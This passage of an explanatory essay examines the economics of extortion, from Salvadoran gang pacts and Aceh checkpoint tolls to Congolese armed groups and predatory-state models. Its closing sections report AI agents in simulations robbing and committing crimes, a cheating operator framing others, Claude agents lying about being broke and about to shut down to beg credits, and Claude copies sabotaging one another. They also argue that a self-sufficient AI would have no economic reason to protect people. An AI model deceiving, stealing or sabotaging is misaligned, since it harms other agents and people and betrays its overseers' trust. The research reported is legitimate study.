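Retail drug prices rose by about 8 percent in contested municipalities relative to single-gang ones. The increase was similar for drugs from other distributors, which suggests that gangs charged those companies more too. Prices of drugs for chronic diseases such as diabetes and asthma rose by about 5 percent. Hospital visits for these diseases rose by about 9 percent, or 1.3 extra visits a month in an average municipality. Total hospital visits did not change significantly.

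The 8 percent increase in drug prices is hard to explain. The distributor's average trip delivered goods worth about $3,500, and a truck that paid extortion paid about $16. Raising that payment by a quarter adds $4, or roughly 0.1 percent of the load's value. The larger increase would require distributors to charge the cost to a few customers, or gangs to demand more from the pharmacies themselves. The second explanation is possible, though the health ministry reported that gangs extorted pharmacies much less often than their suppliers.

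There is also less data on drug prices before the pact than on extortion. The government collected pharmacy data in only three months before monthly collection began in January 2016. The increase in hospital visits is consistent with patients struggling to afford medicine, but the evidence that the pact raised extortion payments is stronger than the evidence that those payments raised drug prices by 8 percent.

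### Lives and payments

Residents were better off only if the lives saved were worth more than the extra payments and higher prices cost them. Brown and colleagues conclude that the cost of higher extortion cancels a sizable part, and perhaps all, of the benefit from fewer killings. They value the lives saved using estimates of the value of a statistical life, which come from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.

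This conclusion depends on how the lives saved by the pact compare with the added extortion, which can be roughly estimated. El Salvador has about six million people, so its 2015 murder rate meant more than 6,000 deaths a year. If the pact halved that number, it saved about 3,000 lives a year. Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer cite an estimate that firms paid gangs $786 million in 2014, about 3 percent of GDP. A 25 percent increase would add just under $200 million, or about $65,000 for each life saved. That is around 16 years of average income, well below most estimates of the value of a statistical life.

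The pact looks worthwhile if we count only the extra payments, but higher prices could change that. If goods worth half of GDP had become 8 percent more expensive, buyers would have lost about $1 billion a year, or $350,000 for each life saved. No one has measured retail prices for most goods, so the true cost could be much closer to that of the extra payments alone. It seems more likely than not that the pact left Salvadorans as a whole better off while it lasted, but this depends heavily on whether other prices rose as much as drug prices did.

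The estimate of lives saved may also be too high because it attributes the whole national decline to the pact, although the government was acting against the gangs at the same time. The pact mainly reduced violence between gangs, so many of the people it saved were probably gang members, who also benefited from the extortion. Other residents may have gained less safety than the fall in the murder rate suggests, while paying higher prices. Salvadorans were skeptical of the 2012 truce for similar reasons. In one poll, 47 percent said it mainly benefited the gangs, and 16 percent said it benefited the general population.

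A truce may also postpone deaths instead of preventing them. After the 2012 truce, the government gradually withdrew the better prison conditions it had given gang leaders. *Killing as Capital* (Jones and Lloyd, 2025) finds that killings rose steadily during this withdrawal and much faster once the government had fully revoked the deal. The 2016 pact did not depend on government concessions in the same way, which may be one reason it lasted longer. But it left the gangs in control of their territories, with more money and fewer enemies.

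The government later attacked that control directly. In March 2022, 87 people were murdered in three days, and authorities blamed MS-13. The legislature suspended constitutional rights and let security forces detain people without a judge's warrant. In *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy*, Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the crackdown reduced the murder rate by 80 percent compared with a weighted average of similar countries, and by 48 percent compared with regions of Honduras.

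For *Bukele Government Dismantled Gang Presence in El Salvador*, Martínez, Martínez and Lemus visited 14 communities that gangs had controlled for years. They report that ten months of emergency rule had undermined both the gangs' hold on territory and their income from extortion, though they do not measure extortion. Unlike the pact, the crackdown seems to have reduced both killings and extortion. It also increased the prison population from 40,000 to 100,000 in less than a year and raised serious concerns about wrongful detention.

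## Checkpoints in Aceh, where separate collectors charged more in total

Truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh had reason to prefer a single collector. They paid soldiers and police at a long series of separate checkpoints, and economic theory predicts that one collector in charge of the whole road would have charged them less in total. The distributor in El Salvador, by contrast, seemed better off when the gangs were divided, because they charged more after they agreed not to fight.

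### How separate tolls add up

When a traveler must pay several collectors who each set their own charge, the total is usually more than a single collector would ask. Such stacked tolls are also called double marginalization or complementary monopoly. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed the theory in the nineteenth century, but the tolls themselves are much older. Gardner, Gaston and Masson (2002), in *Tolling the Rhine in 1254*, count 79 places along the Rhine and its tributaries that served as toll stations at some time between 800 and 1800.

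Suppose the number of truck trips on a road is 100 minus the total toll. A single collector earns the most by charging 50 per trip. Trucks then make 50 trips, and the collector earns 2,500.

Now suppose four collectors each control a barrier on the same road. If each charged 12.50, they would share the 2,500 equally and earn 625 apiece. But a collector that raised its toll to 13.50 would lose only one truck and earn 13.50 × 49 = 661.50. The other three would lose 37.50 between them, but the collector that raised its toll would bear none of that loss. All four have the same incentive, so they keep raising their tolls until each charges 20. When the other three tolls total 60, a collector that charges $p$ earns $p(40 - p)$, which is highest when $p = 20$.

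| Collectors | Each charges | Total toll | Trips | Collectors' joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Four separate collectors together earn 900 less than one would. Drivers lose too, because 30 trips no longer happen and the other 20 cost 30 more each. The waste consists of the lost trips, which would have been worth making at the lower toll. Unlike rivals in a contest, the collectors have spent nothing on weapons.

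Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, give the general condition for $n$ identical collectors:

$$\frac{q'(P)\,P}{q(P)} = -n$$

Here $P$ is the total toll, $q(P)$ is the number of trips at that toll, and $q'(P)$ is how fast trips change as the toll rises. The left side is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in trips when the total toll rises by 1 percent. A single collector raises the toll until another 1 percent increase would reduce trips by 1 percent, while four separate collectors keep raising their tolls until a 1 percent increase in the total toll would reduce trips by 4 percent.

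### One official or all of them

More collectors do not always mean higher charges. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, treated corrupt officials as firms that set bribes to maximize profit. If several officials can each supply the same permit, an applicant can go to the cheapest, so competition lowers the bribe. If the applicant needs a permit from all of them, the bribes add up. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, uses this second case to explain why corruption might have been less wasteful in Communist Russia than after communism, when officials no longer answered to one central authority.

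The market analogy relies on the first case, in which a customer needs only one of the competing sellers. When a victim has to pay every taker, each new one adds to the total charge, and an agreement among the takers can make the victim better off. So we cannot tell just by counting rival takers whether having more of them helps or harms the people who pay.

### Riding with the drivers

Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, had a 30-year civil war between separatist rebels and the Indonesian government that ended in August 2005. Soldiers and police ran checkpoints on the main roads, officially for security, and collected money from truck drivers there. From November 2005 to July 2006, Olken and Barron had local surveyors ride along and record each payment. Drivers usually traveled with an assistant, so the surveyors did not stand out. Asking drivers afterward would have been less reliable,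 since in interviews from about the same time they reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors observed.

The surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments on 304 trips. The payments averaged about $40 a trip, which was 13 percent of the trip's cost and more than the driver and his assistant earned together. About $14 of the $40 went to checkpoints. The rest went to weigh stations, armed convoys, and criminal groups that sold protection from hijacking.

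At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over between $0.55 and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments. A driver who refused to pay risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that would mean several days in court.

### What happened when the troops left

Under the peace agreement, 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police in Aceh left in four waves, the last in January 2006, so Olken and Barron could see how the remaining collectors reacted. The 637-kilometer road from Meulaboh to Medan runs through both Aceh and North Sumatra, where the number of troops and police did not change. On the Aceh part of the road, the average number of checkpoints fell from about 31 in the first two months of the survey to 2.5 in the last two. In North Sumatra it stayed at about 12.

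The North Sumatra officers began to collect more from each truck. When the number of checkpoints on the whole route fell by 1 percent, the average payment at each North Sumatra checkpoint rose by 0.5 to 0.8 percent, depending on the method. A second road to Medan, from the provincial capital Banda Aceh, serves as a comparison because it had lost most of its Aceh checkpoints before the survey began. Payments on that road did not rise in the same way. However, the two areas may have been recovering from the 2004 tsunami at different speeds, which could have affected what drivers were willing to pay.

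Drivers still paid less in total, but their payments fell by a smaller percentage than the number of checkpoints did. Olken and Barron estimate that checkpoints on the two routes fell by 80 percent, from 90 before the withdrawal to 18 after it. If officers had kept charging the same amount at each checkpoint, total payments would also have fallen by 80 percent. Using their smallest estimate of how much officers raised their demands, Olken and Barron calculate a fall of only 51 percent. Their largest estimate implies a fall of about 29 percent. These totals are rough because the figure of 90 comes from interviews, and drivers usually cannot remember how many checkpoints they passed.

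Payments at the remaining checkpoints would have risen whether officers set them separately or a single boss set them all. A single boss would have raised them by enough to keep the total constant, and most of the North Sumatra estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. A second test compares the ten districts along each route, which lost troops at different times. If a district's commander had set the payments, drivers would have paid the same to cross the district however many checkpoints it had. On the Meulaboh road, a 1 percent fall in the number of checkpoints in a district reduced the total paid there by about 0.66 percent. So officers probably set their own charges, at least within districts.

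Olken and Barron could not observe the same road under a single collector, so the claim that a single collector would have charged less rests on their model. The closest comparison is the road between Jakarta and Bandung, on Java, where they ran a small survey in 2005. Drivers there mostly made monthly payments to police officials and associated criminal groups, and paid little at checkpoints. The officials may have centralized collection to keep separate tolls from adding up, but the survey does not show whether drivers paid less overall.

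The model also doesn't easily explain why the payments were so small. Taken literally, it implies that 20 collectors would keep raising their charges until a further 1 percent increase in all of them would cut traffic by 20 percent. That is hard to believe when the payments were a small part of a trip's cost. Olken and Barron suggest that officers might hold back if higher bribes risked a political backlash that closed every checkpoint. That fear would have been reasonable, given what happened after the researchers announced early results at a press conference in April 2006. About two weeks later, the number of checkpoints in Aceh began to fall, eventually by more than a quarter.

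Even if officers were holding back for that reason, separate collection would still push charges up, because each officer would bear only part of the loss from a backlash. Removing a corrupt boss can therefore leave drivers paying more if all the collectors below him stay in place and stop coordinating.

### Why the last checkpoint collected more

The toll example assumes that collectors announce their prices in advance. In Aceh, officers accepted the driver's first offer 87 percent of the time, but bargaining power still affected the amount. Payments were about 17 percent higher when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5 percent higher for each additional officer at the checkpoint.

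When officers bargain with drivers, those at later checkpoints can charge more. Suppose a completed trip is worth 100 to the driver, and each officer can extract 10 percent of what the driver still stands to gain. The last officer gets 10. The officer before him gets 9, because the driver still has to pay that 10 and so stands to gain only 90. The one before that gets 8.10. Money already paid doesn't affect the bargaining, since the driver can't get it back.

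The surveyors rode in both directions, so a checkpoint near the end of one trip was near the start of another. Olken and Barron compare payments at the same checkpoint and find that payments rose by about 16 percent from the beginning to the end of a trip on the Meulaboh road. Payments on the Banda Aceh road show no clear pattern, perhaps because trucks might be stopping in other cities along it, so officers could not tell how much of the journey remained. The increase on the Meulaboh road implies that each officer could extract only about 0.5 percent of the driver's remaining gain. Olken and Barron call this low bargaining power a puzzle.

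### A route with two alternatives

Drivers on the Aceh roads had no good alternative route, so they could not bargain with one set of officers by threatening to go to another. *Bargain to Extort* (Foltz and Li, 2020) studies a West African journey that includes both of Shleifer and Vishny's cases. Trucks from Ouagadougou, in Burkina Faso, to Bamako, in Mali, start on a shared road. It then splits into two branches, through Koury and Hérémakono, which meet again at Bamako. Every truck has to pass the checkpoints on the shared road, but drivers can choose between the branches.

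Mali's government was rebuilding part of the Hérémakono branch until March 2012, and trucks had to use dirt tracks that turned to mud in the rain. This made the branch a worse alternative and gave officers on the Koury branch more power over drivers. During the construction, an average stop on the Koury branch cost about $1 more than it otherwise would have, judging by changes on the other branch, or about 30 percent of the average payment. Officers also kept drivers waiting about two minutes longer.

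On the shared road, total payments per trip were about $7 lower during the construction, relative to those on the Hérémakono branch. Stacked tolls would produce this pattern, since higher charges on the Koury branch would leave officers elsewhere on the journey with less to collect. The evidence is weaker here, because payments per stop on the shared road did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Foltz and Li can compare the construction period only with the roughly six months after it, because the records used in *Competition and Corruption* begin in January 2011, when construction was already under way.

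Competition between the branches did not come close to eliminating bribes, although the simple model predicts it should. An average stop on the branches still cost more than $3. One likely reason is that a driver could choose a branch but then had to pay every officer on it.

Lower bribes benefit drivers who only want to use a public road, but they can harm third parties when the bribe buys permission to do damage. In Indonesia, district heads could allow illegal logging in return for a bribe, so loggers refused in one district could try another. The number of districts nearly doubled between 2000 and 2008, which increased competition among these officials. Olken reports that each additional district in a province raised deforestation by about 4 percent at first and about 8 percent over several years, and lowered wood prices by about 3 percent.

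### What a Salvadoran payment bought

The Salvadoran distributor's trucks also made several payments along a route, but Brown and colleagues find little correlation between the size of a payment and the number of payments elsewhere on the route. With stacked tolls, gangs would have charged more on routes with fewer payments, as the North Sumatra officers did when other checkpoints disappeared.

The probable explanation is that the payments bought different things. In Aceh, drivers paid for passage, and an officer who stopped a truck from finishing its trip also deprived every later checkpoint of a payment. In El Salvador, drivers paid for permission to deliver to shops in a gang's territory. Gangs often stopped trucks on side streets near the shop, and a truck that was only passing through could avoid paying. A gang that asked too much risked losing deliveries in its own area, but this had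 little effect on what a gang in the next town could collect. The gangs may also have known little about what drivers paid elsewhere.

Salvadoran customers faced another kind of stacked charge, because shop prices had to cover both the gang's demand and the distributor's markup. The 2016 pact did not combine those two charges. It also could not lower payments as a single collector might have in Aceh, because the gangs had not been adding tolls on top of one another's.

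## Eastern Congo, where armed groups settled and taxed

In the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, armed groups that controlled a village often taxed it, judged disputes and kept other groups away. In 2009 the Congolese army drove one such group into the forest, and its fighters came back to rob the villages they had protected. As *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains, a taker with a secure hold on territory gains by leaving people able to produce, because he expects to stay and share in what they produce later. Under this theory, as under the theory of stacked tolls, victims have a reason to prefer one taker to several. But in formal models, even a single settled taker can leave people worse off than bandits would.

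### Why a bandit might hold back

Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily but used his army to fight wandering bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson called rulers like Feng stationary bandits and the wanderers roving bandits. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, much as a hunter had little reason to spare a beaver that someone else might kill.

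In an invented example, a village would produce 160 a year if nobody taxed it. Each percentage point of tax cuts output by 1.6, because people work less. A bandit collects the most by taxing at 50 percent, when the villagers produce 80 and he takes 40. He could instead take everything they own, including livestock, tools and seed. That yields 400 once, and the village then produces nothing.

If he cares equally about income now and later, the choice depends on how long he expects to keep the village:

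| Chance of losing the village each year | Expected years of control | Expected total from taxing | Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| 10% | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| 25% | 4 | 160 | 400 |

A bandit will tax the village if his risk of losing it is 5 percent, but plunder it if the risk is 25 percent. Security also affects what he builds. Suppose an irrigation ditch costs 100 and adds 20 a year to output. The villagers would recover the cost in five years, but a bandit who takes half of the extra output would need ten. He therefore digs the ditch only if he expects to stay for more than ten years.

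Olson calls this partial sharing an "encompassing interest". The bandit is still selfish and sets whatever tax brings him the most. The villagers must also believe that he will stay and keep his word. No court can hold an autocrat to a promise, and people who fear confiscation invest less even if it never comes. Olson thinks this gave subjects a selfish reason to want their king to live long. Olson and Martin McGuire published formal proofs of part of the theory in 1996.

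Victims fare better when the armed group is patient, even though patience makes a buyer more likely to seize a mine. Insecurity discourages a buyer from seizing a mine, but it gives whoever already holds the mine more reason to strip it.

### Coltan at the mine, gold in the village

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) studies where armed groups settled in two eastern provinces, North and South Kivu. The government had lost control of much of the region during the wars of the 1990s and kept no useful records, so surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village interviewing households and training local "history specialists", then held a day-long meeting to compare the accounts. People remembered past mineral prices badly, so the analysis uses US prices.

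Two price increases show what attracted the groups. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in its components. The price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose more gradually, especially after 2006, when investors were looking for a safe asset.

Gold is easier for miners to hide than coltan. A coltan miner produced about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carried it away on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms. An armed group could block the path and tax every load. A gold miner produced at most about ten grams a day and could hide it, sometimes by swallowing it.

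Sánchez de la Sierra finds that when the coltan price rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, taxed the ore as it left and protected the miners. They did so mainly near airstrips, because traders flew the ore out. When the gold price rose, groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their earnings, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. In the villages they taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money, and at the mines they sold work permits.

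The effects were moderate. Doubling the coltan price raised a combined measure of control, taxation and protection at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the gold price raised a similar measure in gold-mining villages by 0.33.

One group, the NDC-R, ran an elaborate tax system. In 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census, gave out tax tokens, and charged tolls and a monthly tax on each person. It also taxed business turnover at 10 percent, a rate meant to compete with the government's, which is a rare sign of takers competing on price.

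Settlement began violently. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. The valuable ore gave armed groups a reason to fight over the mines at first and to protect them later.

### What residents received

Sánchez de la Sierra measures how residents fared by combining cattle purchases, weddings (which require a costly payment to the bride's family) and migration into the village. This measure was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a settled militia than with no settled group, and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which also collected illegal taxes. Groups with foreign ties, which made up 37 percent of the cases, brought no clear benefit.

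These comparisons could mislead if groups chose villages that were already getting richer. A second method uses a 2003 peace agreement, under which many groups left the villages they held. With this method, the estimated benefit of a militia is 0.71 standard deviations, and there is again no reliable benefit from the main foreign-backed group. The method assumes that the agreement affected these villages differently from others only by removing the groups, which is hard to verify at the end of a war.

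Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and army units caring more about residents' welfare. But most of the gain under militias came from the larger regional ones, which residents regarded as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases. Village militias, which residents regarded as legitimate in 75 percent of cases, had no clear effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone, so strength may have mattered as much as concern for residents. A taker can also settle, collect taxes and provide protection, as the foreign-backed groups did, without making people better off on balance.

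### What happened when the army drove a group out

Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), a team that included Sánchez de la Sierra, later studied the removal of a settled group, the FDLR, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*. The FDLR descended from the Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who carried out the 1994 genocide. It had few ties to the Congolese population, so goodwill is unlikely to explain its restraint.

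By 2008 the FDLR controlled most of Basile, a remote chiefdom that no car could reach. It collected a per-person tax in 94 percent of its villages there and road tolls in 83 percent. Households paid about $65 a year, perhaps 7 to 11 percent of their income. Attacks by any armed group were half as common in these villages as elsewhere, and some village chiefs had asked the FDLR for protection. At the same time, the FDLR was pillaging villages it did not control.

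In March 2009, about 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers began an operation against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The fighters left Basile's villages without a battle and moved into the surrounding forest. The government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile probably did not determine its timing.

The yearly chance that the FDLR would attack one of its former villages then rose from 7 to 24 percent. Its fighters usually came at night, stayed for an hour or less and often forced villagers to carry away the loot. The raids continued for four or five years, until the state had firmer control and the fighters moved elsewhere.

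Henn and colleagues find little sign that the FDLR was trying to punish the villagers or retake the area. The fighters attacked mostly to steal, and they avoided villages where the army was present. Other armed groups did not increase their attacks in the same way. However, the evidence comes from only 18 villages in Basile, which were more remote than the comparison villages.

The loss of a secure future is also hard to separate from the loss of income. Fighters hiding in a forest needed food and could no longer tax anyone, so raiding was one of the few options left. The study therefore shows more about a group that has lost its territory than about one that still holds territory and expects to lose it. Interviews with fighters help with the second case. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, quotes a fighter who said that when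 his group expected to lose a village, "we make sure to steal as much as possible".

Villagers' yearly tax payments fell from about $17,900 per village to $10,600, which army officers and other officials now collected informally. But while the raids lasted, the yearly risk of kidnapping in a village rose by 24 percentage points and the risk of rape by 18 points. The army had enough control to stop the FDLR from taxing the villages but not enough to keep it out, so the villagers were taxed by one group and raided by another.

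Negotiation led to less violence. The peace agreement that removed many groups in the early 2000s gave fighters posts in the national army, and violence did not rise in the villages they left. These posts probably gave them an alternative to raiding. But the deal also rewarded rebellion, and Henn and colleagues link it to later mutinies and the spread of new armed groups.

### How a ruler can be worse than bandits

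Olson argues that subjects gain from a settled ruler because he provides order and other public goods. Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, question whether subjects gain even when he does. They model rulers who extort taxes for their own ends and may provide protection or other public goods, and find that such a state can produce less and leave people worse off than either organized banditry or anarchy.

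One reason is that the ruler chooses public goods that increase his revenue, and these may not help his subjects. In an invented example, villagers without a road produce 100, and the ruler's collectors can reach and take only 30. A road raises output to 120 but lets the collectors take 60. The ruler's income doubles, while the villagers' falls from 70 to 60. Someone who saw only the new road and the larger harvest might think the villagers had gained.

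Moselle and Polak also find that a "corrupt" state, which makes side deals with bandits, is especially bad for the population. In their model, competition between the state and organized crime typically makes people worse off and brings banditry back close to its level under anarchy.

### Why protectors do not compete for clients

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models lords who sell protection to peasants. The peasants cannot choose the lord who charges least, because they cannot move away from their land and no lord can credibly promise low tribute when he can always take whatever his guards can extract. Lords therefore compete by hiring warriors to capture peasants from one another.

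The model starts with people choosing whether to farm or steal. A peasant who spends a fraction $x$ of his effort on guarding his crops produces $1-x$ and keeps a share $p(x)$ of it, so his income is

$$p(x)(1-x)$$

If $p(x) = x$, a farmer does best by spending half his effort on guarding, which gives him an income of ½ × ½ = 0.25. People switch between farming and stealing until both bring the same income. With 100 people, half become bandits, and total output is 25.

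A ruler can protect peasants more efficiently by hiring guards. But he also takes tribute, and peasants resist him by the same means they use against bandits. The results depend on how well he can overcome that resistance. Here a single ruler also employs an elite staff of 20:

| | Total output | Income of an ordinary person | Rulers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits and no ruler | 25 | 0.25 | – |
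| One ruler, no better at taking than bandits | 32 | 0.25 | 7 |
| One ruler, better at taking than bandits | 24 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Many competing lords | about 25 | 0.25 | almost none |

In the second row, the ruler ends banditry and output rises, but he keeps the whole gain. Ordinary people earn what they did under anarchy, because that is all their resistance can secure. In the third row, a peasant can keep only a share $x^2$ from the ruler, so he puts two thirds of his effort into resistance. Output is then lower than under anarchy, even though there are no bandits left.

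The last row shows the case where anyone can become a lord and each lord needs only a small staff. New lords enter as long as they can earn more than a peasant. Once entry stops, everyone earns about 0.25, so 100 people must produce about 25 in total. The lords and their armed men now consume what the bandits used to take.

Peasants therefore gain nothing when rival lords enter, unlike customers when rival firms enter a market. In Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, peasants would do best by governing and defending themselves. But such communities have to stay small, because each member is tempted to leave defense to others, and defending a small community against neighboring lords takes more resources than its members would save in tribute.

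The sociologist Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, similarly finds that European states resembled protection rackets more than businesses serving willing customers. But the assumption that people cannot leave matters a great deal. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that governments today often offer lower taxes to compete for people and firms that can move, as the NDC-R may have done for traders.

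Their model also leaves out the future, which is central to Olson's argument. A ruler who expected a long reign might take less to encourage farming, if the peasants believed he would keep doing so. Basile under the FDLR looks better than the model's worst case, since villagers paid a moderate share of their income and suffered fewer attacks. But in the wider Congo data, foreign-backed groups protected villages without raising living standards, which is close to the second row of the table.

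Even where a single taker would be better, it may not last, because its profits attract challengers. *Proprietary Public Finance*, a paper on rule for profit, describes competition among such rulers, which it calls "organized anarchy", as the more stable arrangement.

### A taker that does not need its subjects

The Congo studies suggest that people are better off under one secure taker than under several insecure ones, mainly because they are safer. The evidence on income is mixed. Villagers in Basile paid more to the FDLR when its control was secure than they later paid to officials, and the Salvadoran distributor also paid more once the gangs were at peace.

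A longer future makes the villagers safer only if their output is worth enough to the bandit. In the first example, suppose taxing the village brought him only 2 a year instead of 40. Even with a 1 percent chance of losing the village each year, he would expect to collect 200 in total, half of what he could get from plunder.

The coltan boom was a mild version of this problem. As the price rose, armed groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had run in villages near the coltan mines, because taxing ore as it left the mine had become more profitable than taxing the villagers. The groups still had reason to protect the miners, since they needed them to dig the ore, but they would have had less reason if machines had done the digging.

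A ruler may also want something other than income. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as roughly a profit-maximizer, which poorly describes Stalin or Mao. Olson recognizes that rulers spend heavily on military power and prestige, but in his theory these aims still give them a reason to want productive subjects. But *When is a State Predatory?* (1999) argues that economic development can shift political power to new groups, so a ruler who cares about the future may block development to stay in control.

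Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison works as long as cattle are the most profitable use of the land. An AI system that could run its own mines, factories and power plants might get little from taxing people and have more use for the land and electricity they use. Secure control would then give it no economic reason to protect them. The Dutch company held the Banda Islands for well over a century after conquering them, but the prospect of a long reign did not protect the Bandanese, because the company expected to replace them with other workers.

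## What AI agents have done when taking was possible

AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have already had chances to take things that were not theirs, mostly in simulations and tests. They often did, and the rate depended more on the model and its instructions than on the penalties. None of the agents was an independent power with resources of its own, so their conduct is weak evidence about how rival AI systems would fight, though it is better evidence about which kinds of enforcement work on AI agents.

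### Nine agents with land and food

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine agents in a simulated world where they could farm, trade, rob or give things away. All nine used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, ate 1 unit of food a day, and could start one action a day.

The target of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, the chance that agent A beat agent B was

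$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their strengths. An advantage of 0.4, which was large in this world, won only about 60 percent of fights. An agent that conceded became the robber's subordinate for good, along with any subordinates of its own. The robber was supposed to protect it from others, and it could no longer refuse the robber's demands.

All four runs with the standard settings ended with everyone under a single agent. Across 85 runs, most of them with altered settings, the agents behaved very differently once they had a common ruler:

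| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39% | 4% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade offers | 13% | 23% |

Dai and colleagues compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. But much of the result came from how the experiment was set up. Submission was permanent, so the number of independent agents could only fall. The prompt told agents that they were self-centered and free of ethical constraints, and that robbery would raise their standing while farming would not. Hunger explains little of the robbery, because a day's farming on 10 units of land yielded an average of 5 units of food.

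Memory had the largest effect on how quickly a ruler emerged. Agents normally remembered their last 30 interactions, and in one typical run a ruler emerged after 21 days. When agents remembered just one day, it took more than 90 days on average, probably because they forgot their defeats and kept fighting. When the researchers limited the model to its most probable responses, agents did nothing but rob and resist. Changing the number of agents to 5 or 15, or the levels of aggressiveness and greed in the prompt, had little effect.

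### Towns with laws and penalties

In the newest simulations, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (*Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026) ran a simulated town 79 times with ten agents, all using a Grok model from xAI. The agents worked for credits, talked and voted. They could also steal credits, intimidate or punch one another, and burn down buildings.

In one set of runs, agents committed 191 crimes when nobody enforced the rules. They committed 267 when victims and witnesses could report crimes and have the offender punished, and 260 when a signed record made every report provable. When the software blocked the four criminal actions, there were no crimes.

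Victims reported few of the crimes in those runs, partly because they had to go to the police station. In the next set they could report from anywhere, but the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The penalty was too small to make crime unprofitable. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven, but agents reported only about one crime in three. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points even if every report was proven. The penalty per proven report would have had to exceed about 240 points to outweigh the gain, by the same calculation used to set the fine for sabotage in the two-seller example.

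A larger penalty might not have worked either. Anchor, an agent whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed almost 90 percent of the crimes. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict. Switching off the effects of influence removed much of the reward for crime but did not clearly reduce crime. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain, so penalties may have had some effect on agents without such instructions. But these numbers are small, and the prompt also included a statement that proof was certain when it was, which alone could have changed the agents' behavior.

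The last set of runs divided the agents among three organizations, one of which operated the town. When that organization was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let its agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The other organizations' agents kept filing complaints, and none proposed expelling a member of the cheating organization. The Dutch company on Banda had power similar to that of the organization operating the town, because it enforced its own treaties.

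When each organization checked every action for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the system that allowed these checks, and the agents had no way to attack it, so the result is closer to a demonstration than to a test against determined opponents.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five versions of a town based on an earlier one, for 15 days each. The versions had the same rules and starting conditions but used different models. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but nobody punished offenders.

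| Model used by the ten agents | Agents alive at the end | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 10 | Rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 0 | Rose fast until all had died, within four days |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 0 | Very little |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 237 crimes, most of them early |

The agents seem to have died because they ran out of energy, not because others attacked them. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town, and only 24 of the 237 were thefts. Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the logs and found that crime gave the offender nothing of value. These towns are therefore better evidence about harm without a purpose than about taking for profit.

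The agents' behavior seemed to depend on the agents around them as well as on the model. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one, including two thefts. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models and report one run per town in detail, although repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes.

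The Claude town was the most peaceful, but it also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent that still had credits begged others for more, saying it had none and would shut down. Leeson would call this peaceful theft. Agents that never rob anyone may still need some protection against fraud.

### Sabotage, truces and price-fixing

AI agents can come into conflict without being told to be hostile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging one another.

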